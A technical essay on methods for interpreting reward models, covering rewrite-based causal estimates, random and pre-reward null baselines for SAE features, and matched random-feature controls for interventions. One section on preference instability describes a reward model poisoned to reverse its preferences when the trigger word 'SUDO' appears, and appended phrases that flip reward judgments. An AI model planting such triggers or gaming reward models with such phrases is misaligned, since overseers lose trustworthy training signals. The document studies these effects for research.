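The researchers tested the double-rewrite method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because the rewriting model had also corrected the typos. A single rewrite would indicate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel without the typos and scored −5.6 again, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the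 single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The correction matters for length too. ArmoRM scored an informal answer about video games at 0.117, a longer rewrite at 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite at 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite and 0.007 with a double rewrite. The first rewrite had also turned lowercase fragments into polished sentences. Across several leading reward models, comparing long and short responses gave much larger length effects than double rewriting. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

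This doesn't conflict with the feature that tracked word count, since raters and reward models can prefer longer responses because they tend to contain more information, even if extra words alone raise scores little. But this does suggest caution about the RM-Bench gap, because a language model wrote the plainer styles by rewriting the originals once and may have changed more than the style.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, assuming that the side effects follow the same distribution in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute. Length may violate the first assumption, because lengthening a response requires new material while shortening removes some. Some attributes also don't fit every text. When the rewriting model was prompted to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back,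 its output described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

The formula also works if $R$ is a single feature's reward contribution instead of the whole score. If a feature labeled "cites a source" contributes less after the first rewrite removes the citation, and its contribution doesn't return when the second rewrite restores it, the feature was probably responding to a side effect of the rewriting. The differences can be tested with a sign-flip test that flips the signs of all differences from the same prompt together.

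### Testing what a feature adds

Rewriting requires a named attribute. For a feature whose meaning is uncertain, the researcher can instead check whether it predicts preferences better than the surface of the text does. Let $x$ hold the surface measures of a response, such as its word count and its numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases. The full model predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\gamma \cdot (x_A - x_B) + \beta\,(f_A - f_B)\big),$$

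and the baseline leaves out the term with $\beta$. The researcher fits both on one set of pairs and compares their average loss on another, keeping all pairs from a prompt in the same set. Choosing the feature must also happen on the first set, or the selection problem from the study of good and bad solutions returns.

If the longer response wins 60% of the time, knowing only which one is longer lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.673. A feature that only identifies the longer response gives the same 0.020 improvement on its own, but adds nothing once length is in the baseline. To judge a small improvement, the researcher shuffles the feature's differences among response pairs with similar length and format gaps, refits the full model, and remeasures the improvement. Repeating this gives the null distribution. For a claim about the reward model instead of the raters, the target should be the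 reward model's own score gap.

The size of an improvement matters as well as its statistical significance. Chen and colleagues found real differences between raters, but information about the individual rater improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of all raters together improved it by 1.11 points.

Building the baseline in stages is useful, first with length, then formatting, and finally counts of words and short phrases like those in Nagilla and colleagues' classifier. The last stage is the hardest to interpret because a genuine citation feature carries much of the same information as the phrase "according to". If the feature adds nothing at this stage, the reward model may still use it, but the researcher could have found the same pattern by counting words.

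## Rerunning the analysis on untrained and pre-reward models

A researcher can look for a preference pattern without a reward model by counting words or by using an untrained network. The untrained network has the reward model's architecture and processes the same text, but it has learned nothing. If the researcher repeats the whole analysis on it, with a new dictionary and a new reward head, and gets similar results, those results come from the text and the method. The saliency-map tests also randomized networks, mostly to check whether an explanation changes. Here every explanation will change, so the researcher checks whether the new ones look any worse.

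Developers train a reward model at least twice, first on ordinary text and then on preferences, so researchers can rerun the analysis at several earlier stages. The table starts with the network least like the finished reward model. An embedding is the learned vector that represents a token at the network's input.

| Network | How to make it | A finding that also appears here did not need |
|---|---|---|
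| Weights at initialization | Use the weights from before the first training step | Any training |
| Random weights at the trained scale | Redraw each weight matrix with its trained mean and variance | Anything learned except the size of the weights |
| The same, with embeddings kept | Redraw everything except the token vectors | Anything learned beyond single tokens |
| Pre-reward model with a fitted head | Freeze the language model and fit $w$ to the preferences | Any change that preference training made below the head |
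| Finished reward model | Leave it as it is | |

### Features of a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested all three kinds of random network in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers also released the weights from before training. For each version of each model, they trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates, with 32 active at a time.

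They drew 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. In the scoring test, called fuzzing, they gave the Llama model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. As a control, they kept Pythia's trained weights but replaced the embeddings with noise drawn afresh for each token, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

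For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The usual reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random networks. Networks with random weights scaled to match the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than networks with their initial weights did, especially in the size of the SAE activations. Initial weights may therefore be too weak a baseline.

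Descriptions of features in random networks can sound like real findings. In a network with all weights redrawn, one feature in layer 20 was most active on the token "Stark", in passages about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Its description begins "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw this description in a list of features that raise a reward could easily think the feature represented deference to authority.

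Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained network from the random ones. For each feature, they took the passages that activated it most and computed the share $p_t$ of the total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as features in later layers responded to ideas that many words can express. In the random networks it stayed low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

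High entropy alone doesn't show that training created a feature, since the noise control had the highest entropy. Its features were active on many unrelated tokens that no description fit. In the random networks, the features that were active on many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A researcher could count such features in the reward model and in the random networks. But a feature with low entropy can still matter. For example, a reward model may well depend on a feature for the double asterisks that mark bold text, which is active on a single token.

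### Why random networks look interpretable

A random network passes on structure that is really in its input. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each input $x$ is a mixture of a few active causes out of many. Write $z$ for the list of causes, nearly all of them zero, and $D$ for the matrix of their directions, so that $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

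$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The random layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few causes are active. If one cause is the word "Stark", an SAE can find it both before and after the layer.

Random layers may also add structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, a few features could reconstruct its outputs about as well for pure noise inputs as for inputs with sparse causes. They don't settle which of the two effects explains the Pythia results.

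An SAE trained on a random network may therefore describe that network correctly, but the description is of the text, which the network has barely processed. SAEs may still learn something extra from trained networks, but according to the paper, average description scores don't show it.

In other settings, random networks did clearly worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and repeated this with random weights. The random version had many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". The researchers could not make sense of its other features, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower at the smallest Pythia size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

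Board games are another exception. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs recovered meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that in language a concept is often tied to a rare word, so a feature for the word looks like a feature for the concept. A chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, depends on the whole position rather than a single token. Many of the properties that raters are supposed to reward, such as correctness, also depend more on context than on any one token. Random networks should be easier to beat on those properties than on politeness or formatting, which have their own words and symbols.

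The overlap in scores may be due more to the scoring method than to SAEs. agarriga makes this argument in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, and one of Heap and colleagues' checks supports it. They trained deliberately poor SAEs with only twice as many features as coordinates and four active at a time. Reconstruction got clearly worse, but the description scores hardly changed. The scores aren't completely insensitive to SAE quality, since they fell sharply in the later layers for SAEs trained on one million tokens. Adding weakly activating passages, as in Shen's harder naming test, might separate trained and random networks better.

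### Probes that a random network can match

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain imaging study in which a standard analysis found a response to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper tests three well-known kinds of probing results against 100 random versions of each network.

| Property | Network | Random version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights redrawn | No layer distinguishable from random |
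| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights redrawn | Only the middle layers above random |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Embeddings kept | Late layers above random |

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's hidden states over each text and trained a linear probe on 1,000 texts. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat the random networks. Averaging helps explain this. If each word has its own random vector, the average over a review is a compressed word count, and words like "wonderful" and "boring" are enough to predict many ratings. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have made it significant.

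The part-of-speech result is consistent with BERT's other layers also containing this information. A probe can learn most words' part of speech from the token alone, and the information remains after a pass through random layers. The trained network's contribution is its improvement over the random network. Using guessing as the baseline greatly overstates that contribution.

In the experiment on places, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers kept more of it. By the final layers, the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random results. Because this null keeps the trained embeddings, the random and trained networks are identical before the first layer, and comparing them can't reveal anything learned in the embeddings. The null suits a claim about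 what the layers compute, but it is too strict for a claim that training taught the network geography.

### Giving an untrained network a reward

An untrained network has no reward to explain, so the researcher has to give it one. Attaching the finished model's head is easiest, but that head was fitted to the finished model's hidden states and would be no better than a random vector on the untrained network's. The network would then fail because of the head, and the result would reveal little about the features. The comparison is fairer if the researcher refits everything that depends on the network, including the head.

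| Part of the analysis | On the untrained network |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs and their division into training and test sets | Keep |
| Hidden states | Recompute |
| SAE | Retrain with the same size, sparsity and amount of text |
| Reward head | Refit with the same loss on the same training pairs |
| Top features and their descriptions | Select and describe again by the same rules |
| Test statistic | Recompute on the same test pairs |

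The refitted head can still learn something from a random transformer. If attention is spread roughly evenly, the last token's hidden state blends all the earlier tokens. The head could use this blend to reward responses that contain "according" or a line break, much as Nagilla and colleagues' text classifier separated good from bad solutions by their words. The null therefore includes some of the surface cues that a length or format baseline would miss.

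These cues are faint because a word that appears once in a 400-token response contributes only 1/400 of an evenly weighted average. If the differences between paired responses are ten times smaller than in the trained network, their variance is 100 times smaller, and the penalty on large weights is effectively 100 times stronger. The head would then learn little, making the null too easy to beat. Rescaling the differences to match the trained network's total variance before fitting avoids this. The researcher should also report the refitted head's accuracy on the test pairs to show whether it learned anything.

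Trained weights can also be far more concentrated in a few directions than redrawn weights. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers, the strongest direction accounts for only about 4/4096, or 0.1%, of the sum of squares. This alone may explain a difference in cosines between the reward model and the random network. One remedy is to keep each trained matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its directions, and randomize the directions.

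Even a well-built random network is a weak baseline for a reward model, because any competent language model would beat it, including one never trained on preference data.

### The pre-reward model as the sharper null

If a citation feature is missing from a random network, the reward model may still have learned it from books and web pages during pretraining rather than from the raters. To attribute the feature to the raters, the researcher has to compare the reward model with the language model it was trained from.

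Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* how much a reward model can depend on the language model it was built from. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by score. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma language models gave to these words, both before and after chat tuning.

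The researchers then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped changing. The gap became small only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A large gap remained between two other models that a different group trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method deliberately preserved the language model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

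These experiments measured scores for single words rather than features, but they show how an attribution could go wrong. A researcher who found a "freedom" feature with a large reward contribution in a Llama-based model might conclude that raters value freedom, even though the same raters' data would have produced a different ranking in a Gemma-based model.

The pre-reward model needs a head before it can produce a comparable score. Fitting one to the true preferences keeps the raters' influence on the head and removes their influence on the layers below. Fitting one to scrambled preferences removes both. Suppose a citation feature contributes these average shares of the score gap on test pairs, with all four heads fitted in the same way:

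| Hidden states from | Head fitted to scrambled labels | Head fitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-reward model | 1% | 6% |
| Finished reward model | 2% | 9% |

The share rises from 1% to 6% because the language model already had a feature that a head could use to predict preferences. Training the layers below the head added 3 percentage points. One of those points also appears with scrambled labels, perhaps because the feature now varies more between responses. If the bottom right figure had also been 6%, the feature would still matter to the reward, but there would be no evidence that preference training had strengthened it.

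This table tests whether reward training recruited a feature, meaning that the feature exists in both models and contributes more in the finished one. It does not test whether training created the feature. To show that, a researcher has to search the pre-reward model's dictionary and find no counterpart. Since a single SAE can miss a feature by chance, a fair comparison requires training several SAEs on the pre-reward model and checking whether the new feature's best match is worse than the matches usually found between those SAEs.

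Some designs prevent preference training from creating features. Zhang and colleagues kept their SAE's encoder fixed, so preference training could change when a feature is active but could not add a feature to the dictionary.

The choice of pre-reward model also matters. Christian and colleagues started their reward models from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, and chat models have usually already been through preference training. A feature that appears in both the chat model and the reward model may still come from an earlier set of human preferences. For a claim about preference training in general, the model from before chat tuning is the better null.

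Nadaf projected the hidden state at each layer onto the reward head $w$ and recorded where the score gap first reached half its final size. In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way up the network. This may mean that preferences form late, or only that $w$ matches earlier layers poorly because it was fitted to the last one. A head fitted to the last layer of the pre-reward model would have the same disadvantage, so if the gap also appeared late there, that would favor the second explanation.

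### How well a fitted head does

The accuracy of a head on a frozen language model varies with the model and the data. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) fitted a head to a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model using 32,000 pairs from a public collection of human preferences. On 8,000 other pairs, the head chose the preferred response 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always choosing the longer response. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%. By contrast, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear head on frozen models of images and text is enough for strong reward modeling, and that the signals it picks up depend on the layer it reads. It also notes that models with similar benchmark scores can have different strengths, so equal accuracy wouldn't show that a fitted head and a finished reward model use the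 same features.

Kirin's first version reported 84.5% accuracy for the linear head. That figure came from testing the head on examples derived from its own training pairs, and it did not hold once each pair was confined to either the training set or the test set. The second version's accuracy was four to five points too low. It cut off the ends of long conversations, which removed the only part where the two responses differed and made about 8% of the test pairs identical.

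Both errors would distort a comparison with a finished reward model. A null of 84.5% could make preference training look almost useless, while a null that is too low makes preference training appear responsible for what the language model had already learned. A last-token head may also underestimate the pre-reward model, because ordinary language model training doesn't require the last token to summarize the quality of a response. Kirin averaged the hidden states over up to 384 tokens instead. Fitting heads to both the last token and the average would show how much the choice matters.

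### Features before and after preference training

An early comparison by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues shows what the model from before tuning contributes as a null baseline. They used reinforcement learning to make the smallest Pythia model write positive continuations of film reviews, then trained two SAEs of different sizes on both the tuned model and the original. To filter out accidents of training, they kept the features on which each model's two SAEs agreed best. GPT-4 described 50 features from the tuned model, and 21 of the descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films.

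Of the 50 descriptions for the original model, 13 also mentioned film opinions, compared with 21 for the tuned model. The difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, though the tuned model's count would look like a clear effect of the reward if taken alone. Marks and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the original model really devoted so many features to film opinions, and pointed out that all the example passages were film reviews, which would lead GPT-4 to mention films. They also acknowledged that they had not shown that the tuned model had internalized the reward.

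Later studies compare features more directly, though most of them examine chatbots trained on preferences or rewards, not reward models. A common tool is the *crosscoder*, an SAE trained on two models at once, in which every feature has one activation pattern and a separate direction for each model. If the directions have lengths $\|d_{\text{before}}\|$ and $\|d_{\text{after}}\|$, the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\|d_{\text{after}}\|}{\|d_{\text{before}}\| + \|d_{\text{after}}\|}$$

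is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one found only in the trained model. The angle between the directions shows whether training rotated the feature.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied this to six preference-training methods and three language models. Most features were shared in every case, so a typical feature is more likely to have been recruited than created, at least in chatbots. Some of the methods made it easier for a linear probe to tell chosen from rejected responses, while two made it harder in two of the models.

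They also followed one highly active feature per model. The feature weakened sharply after training with one method, ORPO, in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. This may have happened because ORPO damaged the whole model, rather than because it suppresses certain features. ORPO also lowered Llama's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM's barely changed. Following a random set of equally active features would show whether this one weakened more than the rest.

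A crosscoder can also produce features that only seem to belong to one model. Sinha and colleagues note that the pressure to use few features causes this, and they limited it by forcing 6% of their features to be shared. A researcher could measure the problem by training a crosscoder on two models that differ only in random details of their training and counting how many features appear in just one.

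Another approach is to apply the same SAE throughout training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this for models that earn rewards for solving math problems. It looked for features whose average activation correlated with the reward at 0.8 or higher during training. The features that grew were mostly for paragraph breaks, line breaks, Markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. This fits the models' accuracy, which rose strongly when the grading was strict about format but only modestly when it was lenient.

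The correlations themselves are weak evidence. As with the drifting neurons, a feature that changes steadily during training will correlate with a steadily rising reward even if neither affects the other.

All of these comparisons lack a null model that went through the same training with meaningless preferences. To build one, the researcher takes the pre-reward model, scrambles which response counts as chosen in each pair, and trains the whole network for the same number of steps as the real reward model. Features that change as much in this model as in the real one changed because of training in general, not because of what the raters preferred. Refitting only the head can't distinguish between these two causes.

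This null requires a full training run for each scrambled copy, which is more practical with smaller models. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models on networks of 2 and 3 billion parameters by adjusting a small set of added weights, and released the code and checkpoints. A three-model crosscoder could compare the real reward model, the one trained on scrambled preferences, and their shared starting point. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses this kind of crosscoder to compare two differently trained models with the model they both started from. If a feature is strong in the real reward model and weak in the other two, that would be good evidence that the preferences created it.

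## Testing interventions against matched random features

A feature may have no effect on the score even if preference training clearly created it. A researcher has to measure the feature's intervention effect to find out. Contributions take much less compute to calculate, so it would be useful if they predicted intervention effects.

Nadaf tested this on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using whole components instead of SAE features. Each model has 64 components, an attention part and a feed-forward part in each of 32 layers. Nadaf used activation patching, replacing one component's output on the chosen response with its output on the rejected response and measuring how far the score moved. Nadaf then ranked the components by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect, and correlated the two rankings.

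| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward layers contributed most, with 5.60 points from the final one, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward layer moved the score by 30.31 points, although its contribution was unremarkable.

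Nadaf explains this by redundancy. Suppose one component adds two points to the reward for a citation, and a later component adds two points only if the earlier one has not. The earlier component contributes two points, but removing it doesn't change the reward because the later one adds them instead. Now suppose both components read a citation signal from a component near the input, whose own output is perpendicular to the reward head. That component contributes zero points, but removing it lowers the reward by two.

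Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward layer, because no later layer can compensate for it. Only the final normalization and the head follow it, so replacing its output at the last token should change the score roughly in line with its contribution, apart from the normalization's rescaling. The patching procedure could explain the result instead. Nadaf's appendix describes copying activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the chosen response is longer, its last token keeps its original output, so patching the last feed-forward layer can't affect the score.

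The same procedure may exaggerate the effect of the early layers. It replaces the early processing of each word in the chosen response with that of the word at the same position in the rejected one, which probably garbles the text. The gap between two helpfulness responses averaged 6.4 points in Skywork, so an effect of 30.31 is almost five times what switching responses entirely would typically produce, and much of it may come from this garbling.

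The sample is also very small, with one pair per dimension, as Nadaf acknowledges. If each model's three correlations are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for their average is −0.73 to 0.21 for Skywork and −0.58 to 0.52 for ArmoRM. The published p-values, as low as 0.0002, are calculated as if the 64 components of one pair were independent, but contributions and patching effects both change gradually with depth. The results show that a large contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect, but they can't establish how closely the two agree in general. Patching all components for one pair takes about 30 minutes on one GPU, so 30 pairs would take about 15 hours.

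### What an arbitrary edit does

An intervention needs its own null because any large enough edit moves the score. For a small edit $e$ to a hidden state, the score changes by about $g \cdot e$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that hidden state. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $g$, just as it does with a reward head. If an edit along $g$ moved the score by 6.4 points, a random edit of the same length would typically move it by 0.1. Larger edits push the hidden state outside the range that later layers were trained on, and the score can then change a lot regardless of the edit's direction.

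Damage can even look like an improvement. Suppose an edit turns a share $q$ of the model's decisions into coin flips. An accuracy of $a$ then becomes

$$a + q\,(0.5 - a).$$

An edit with $q = 0.4$ lowers the model's accuracy on pairs from 90% to 74%, but raises it from 20% to 32%. Researchers who want to correct a bias usually test on pairs where the bias misleads the model, so the model's starting accuracy is often below 50%.

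### What to match

The null edits random features in the same way as the tested ones, and the two should match in six properties.

| Property | How to match it | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Draw features from the same SAE | Later layers amplify or weaken edits by different amounts |
| Firing rate | Choose features active on about as many responses | Most random features are inactive, so removing them does nothing |
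| Token positions | Edit the same tokens, or the same kinds of token | One edit may reach only formatted or only long responses |
| Edit size | Give the total edit the same length at each token | The larger edit does more damage |
| Number of features | Compare sets of ten with sets of ten | A single feature rarely matches the effect of ten |
| Reconstruction | Use the SAE's reconstruction in both runs or in neither | Reconstruction error affects only one of them |

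Adding the tested feature's direction at the final layer has an effect nearly equal to its reward alignment times a constant, as in Nadaf's dose-response curves, so an intervention there provides little evidence beyond the alignment itself.

Matching each feature's size separately isn't enough when a set contains related features. Suppose ten features each have an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1. If the directions are perpendicular, removing all ten makes an edit of length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. If every pair has a cosine of 0.3, the length is $\sqrt{10 + 90 \times 0.3} \approx 6.1$. Ten formatting features could therefore have a larger effect than ten unrelated ones because their directions are similar, which makes the combined edit longer.

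Researchers can build the null in two ways. Removing comparable features wherever they are active tests whether the chosen feature matters more than they do. Keeping the chosen feature's tokens and edit sizes but randomizing the direction tests whether the direction matters. This second null should use the same random direction for every token, because 100 unit-length edits add up to a length of 100 in a shared direction but only about 10 in independent random directions.

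### Random directions from the same dictionary

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this second design to test whether SAE features can stop language models from revealing personal data. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They then trained SAEs at three depths of each model, giving 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. For each combination, they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct details, and tested it on 50 other patients with nine prompt formats.

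The edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution to the hidden state. Seventeen of the 36 features passed the usual test, which requires only that the log-probability fall. Lee and colleagues also required the correct details to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and both effects to be at least five times those of random directions. Only one feature passed, the one for names in the middle layer of Llama. When the required ratio was lowered to two, three features passed.

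The result also depended on how Lee and colleagues drew the random directions. An isotropic direction, drawn uniformly at random, is nearly perpendicular to every direction the network uses, so they also tried the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same SAE.

| Feature for names | Against isotropic directions | Decoder directions with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | Almost 2,000 times as strong | 0 of 20 |
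| Llama, layer 8 | Stronger | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | About a third as strong | 20 of 20 |

The layer 8 feature shows why isotropic directions can be too weak a baseline. It reduced the log-probability by 4.57, clearly more than isotropic directions did, but most other features' directions worked better at the same tokens and the same size. Its effect came largely from moving the hidden state along a direction the network uses, and many such directions would also work. The feature that passed also had few side effects. Suppressing it changed accuracy on three knowledge tests by at most one point, while suppressing the Gemma feature or a similar one in Qwen lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points.

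A good null can still fail if the experiment compares the wrong quantity. In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues chose features by how often they were active and reported that 146 of 150 were indistinguishable from random directions. But they compared how much of an effect remained after each edit. For emails in Llama, having the correct address in the text raised its log-probability by 3.560, and 3.559 of that increase remained after a random edit. An increase of 2.560 would have remained if removing a feature had lowered the log-probability by 1. The ratio of 2.560 to 3.559 is 0.72, which is within the range of 0.5 to 2 that counted as indistinguishable. Comparing the changes, 1 and 0.001, would have revealed the difference.

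### Four edited reward models

Researchers have made similar claims about reward models, with fewer controls. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the four studies below, edits the reward head instead of the hidden states.

| Study | Edit | Main result | Closest thing to a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Set ten formatting features to zero | Accuracy on hard pairs rises by 7.3 points | No random features or plain reconstruction |
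| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Suppress 200 features | Restores up to 95% of flipped preferences | 200 random features, in one model |
| Shi and colleagues | Multiply one safety feature by five | Good safety responses gain 1.04 points | The same edit on ordinary chat |
| Liu and colleagues | Remove directions from the reward head | Accuracy rises by 7 to 18 points | Decoder directions |

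### Ten formatting features

To find their ten features, Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They searched the ten lowest layers, where their borrowed SAEs fit well, for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They then tested the six edited reward models on RM-Bench. In its hard pairs, the incorrect response has richer formatting. In its easy pairs, the correct response does, and in its normal pairs, both responses have the same style. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard pairs, fell by 5.1 on easy pairs and fell by 1.0 on normal pairs.

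Random noise can't explain the improvement on hard pairs. It would have lowered accuracy on normal pairs much more, and it couldn't raise accuracy above 50%, whereas two of the models started above 50% on hard pairs and still improved.

Damage limited to the formatted text is harder to rule out. The ten features activate mainly on formatting marks such as asterisks, so the edit mostly affects formatted responses. If any disturbance at those tokens lowers the score, the formatted response loses points in every pair. That would help on hard pairs, hurt on easy ones and roughly cancel out on normal ones, which is the pattern Sun and colleagues found.

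One of their own results makes this explanation more plausible. When they applied the ten features found in Skywork to another reward model, Tulu, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Removing only a bonus for formatting should have made the two figures equal, but accuracy ended up higher on hard pairs, so formatting now lowered the score. Sun and colleagues suggest that the features also carry information about clarity and structure that Tulu uses, which could also explain the drop on easy pairs.

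Their main comparison doesn't settle whether the SAE is necessary, though they conclude that it is. They subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states, and accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. But this edit isn't matched in size or position, so the result shows only that a cruder edit does more harm.

A test of how many example pairs the method needs gives some indirect evidence that the choice of features matters. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of Skywork's ten features stayed the same, but the gain on hard pairs fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. Both runs replaced hidden states with SAE reconstructions, so reconstruction alone probably doesn't produce the full gain. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of features may lie in different layers, and the method reconstructs only the layers it edits.

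Sun and colleagues varied the number of features from 5 to 50. Adding a run with zero features would measure the effect of reconstruction. A second run would edit the same tokens by the same amount, but along random decoder directions from the same layers. If accuracy on hard pairs still rose by about seven points in this second run, the gain would come from disturbing formatted text.

### Two hundred unstable features

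*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes the random-feature control that the other studies lack. It examines response pairs that a reward model judged correctly until someone changed the text without changing its meaning. One change is a paraphrase, and another adds a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse response. The third adds the word "SUDO" to the prompt, which works only in a model deliberately poisoned to reverse its preferences when that word appears. The method suppresses the 200 features whose average activation rises most after the change.

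For the poisoned model, the study repeated the edit with 200 features drawn at random from the SAE's 16,384. Accuracy starts at zero because the poisoning had flipped every test pair. The number of test pairs reflects the study's 30% holdout.

| Change to the text | Test pairs | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | About 158 | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Added phrases | About 137 | 50.4% | 27.0% |
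| Trigger word | 474 | 95.1% | 14.1% |

For paraphrases, the selected features restored just one more preference than the random ones. Without the control, 35.4% would have looked like a partial success.

Random features can restore so many preferences because the study made its test pairs by rewriting each response repeatedly until the preference flipped. The wrong response therefore often wins only narrowly, and a small disturbance can reverse the result. The trigger word involved no such search, and random features restored far fewer preferences there. Narrow margins would also explain why the random edit flipped over a third of the paraphrased pairs but only 13% of the originals.

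The trigger-word result is strong evidence that the choice of features matters, but the random features weren't matched to the selected ones. The method selects features that become very active on the changed text, while many features drawn from the whole dictionary are probably inactive there. The selected features may therefore produce a much larger edit. The study notes that both edits leave about the same accuracy on the original pairs, 95.6% and 95.8% for the trigger word. But the selected features are mostly inactive on the original text, so this comparison is weak evidence about the size of the edit on the changed text. A matched null would draw random features that are about as active as the selected ones on prompts containing the trigger.

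The study tested the random features only on the poisoned model. In a Llama-based Skywork model, suppressing the selected features restored 29.5% of preferences after paraphrasing and 25.2% after added phrases. These figures are close to those from random features in the poisoned model, so they can't be credited to the selected features without also testing random features in the Skywork model.

Some of the side effects seem to come from reconstruction, because the method replaces the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction before suppressing any features. In a Qwen-based reward model, the study selected features separately for two datasets and two kinds of change. All four edits lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%, and such similar losses suggest a common cause. Accuracy on safety questions hardly changed, while accuracy on questions with several equally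 good answers fell from 84% to about 30% or less. This pattern is consistent with the SAE's training data, which included only the dialogues the study uses for safety, so the SAE may reconstruct other kinds of text poorly. The study's second method, which adds a learned correction to the score and leaves the hidden states unchanged, kept accuracy above 82%. Running the model on reconstructions without suppressing any features would directly measure how much accuracy is lost to reconstruction.

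### One safety feature

Shi and colleagues present their intervention as preliminary. They chose a feature associated with refusing harmful requests and multiplied its activation by five. This raised the chosen responses' scores by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat pairs. They conclude that the feature is a safety-specific mechanism and not just a correlate of one.

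The chat pairs can't serve as a null for that conclusion, because the feature is inactive on them and rescaling an inactive feature changes nothing. Any other feature that raises the score and is active on the same responses as SARM's reweighted safety feature would give the same result, including a feature for apologetic phrases.

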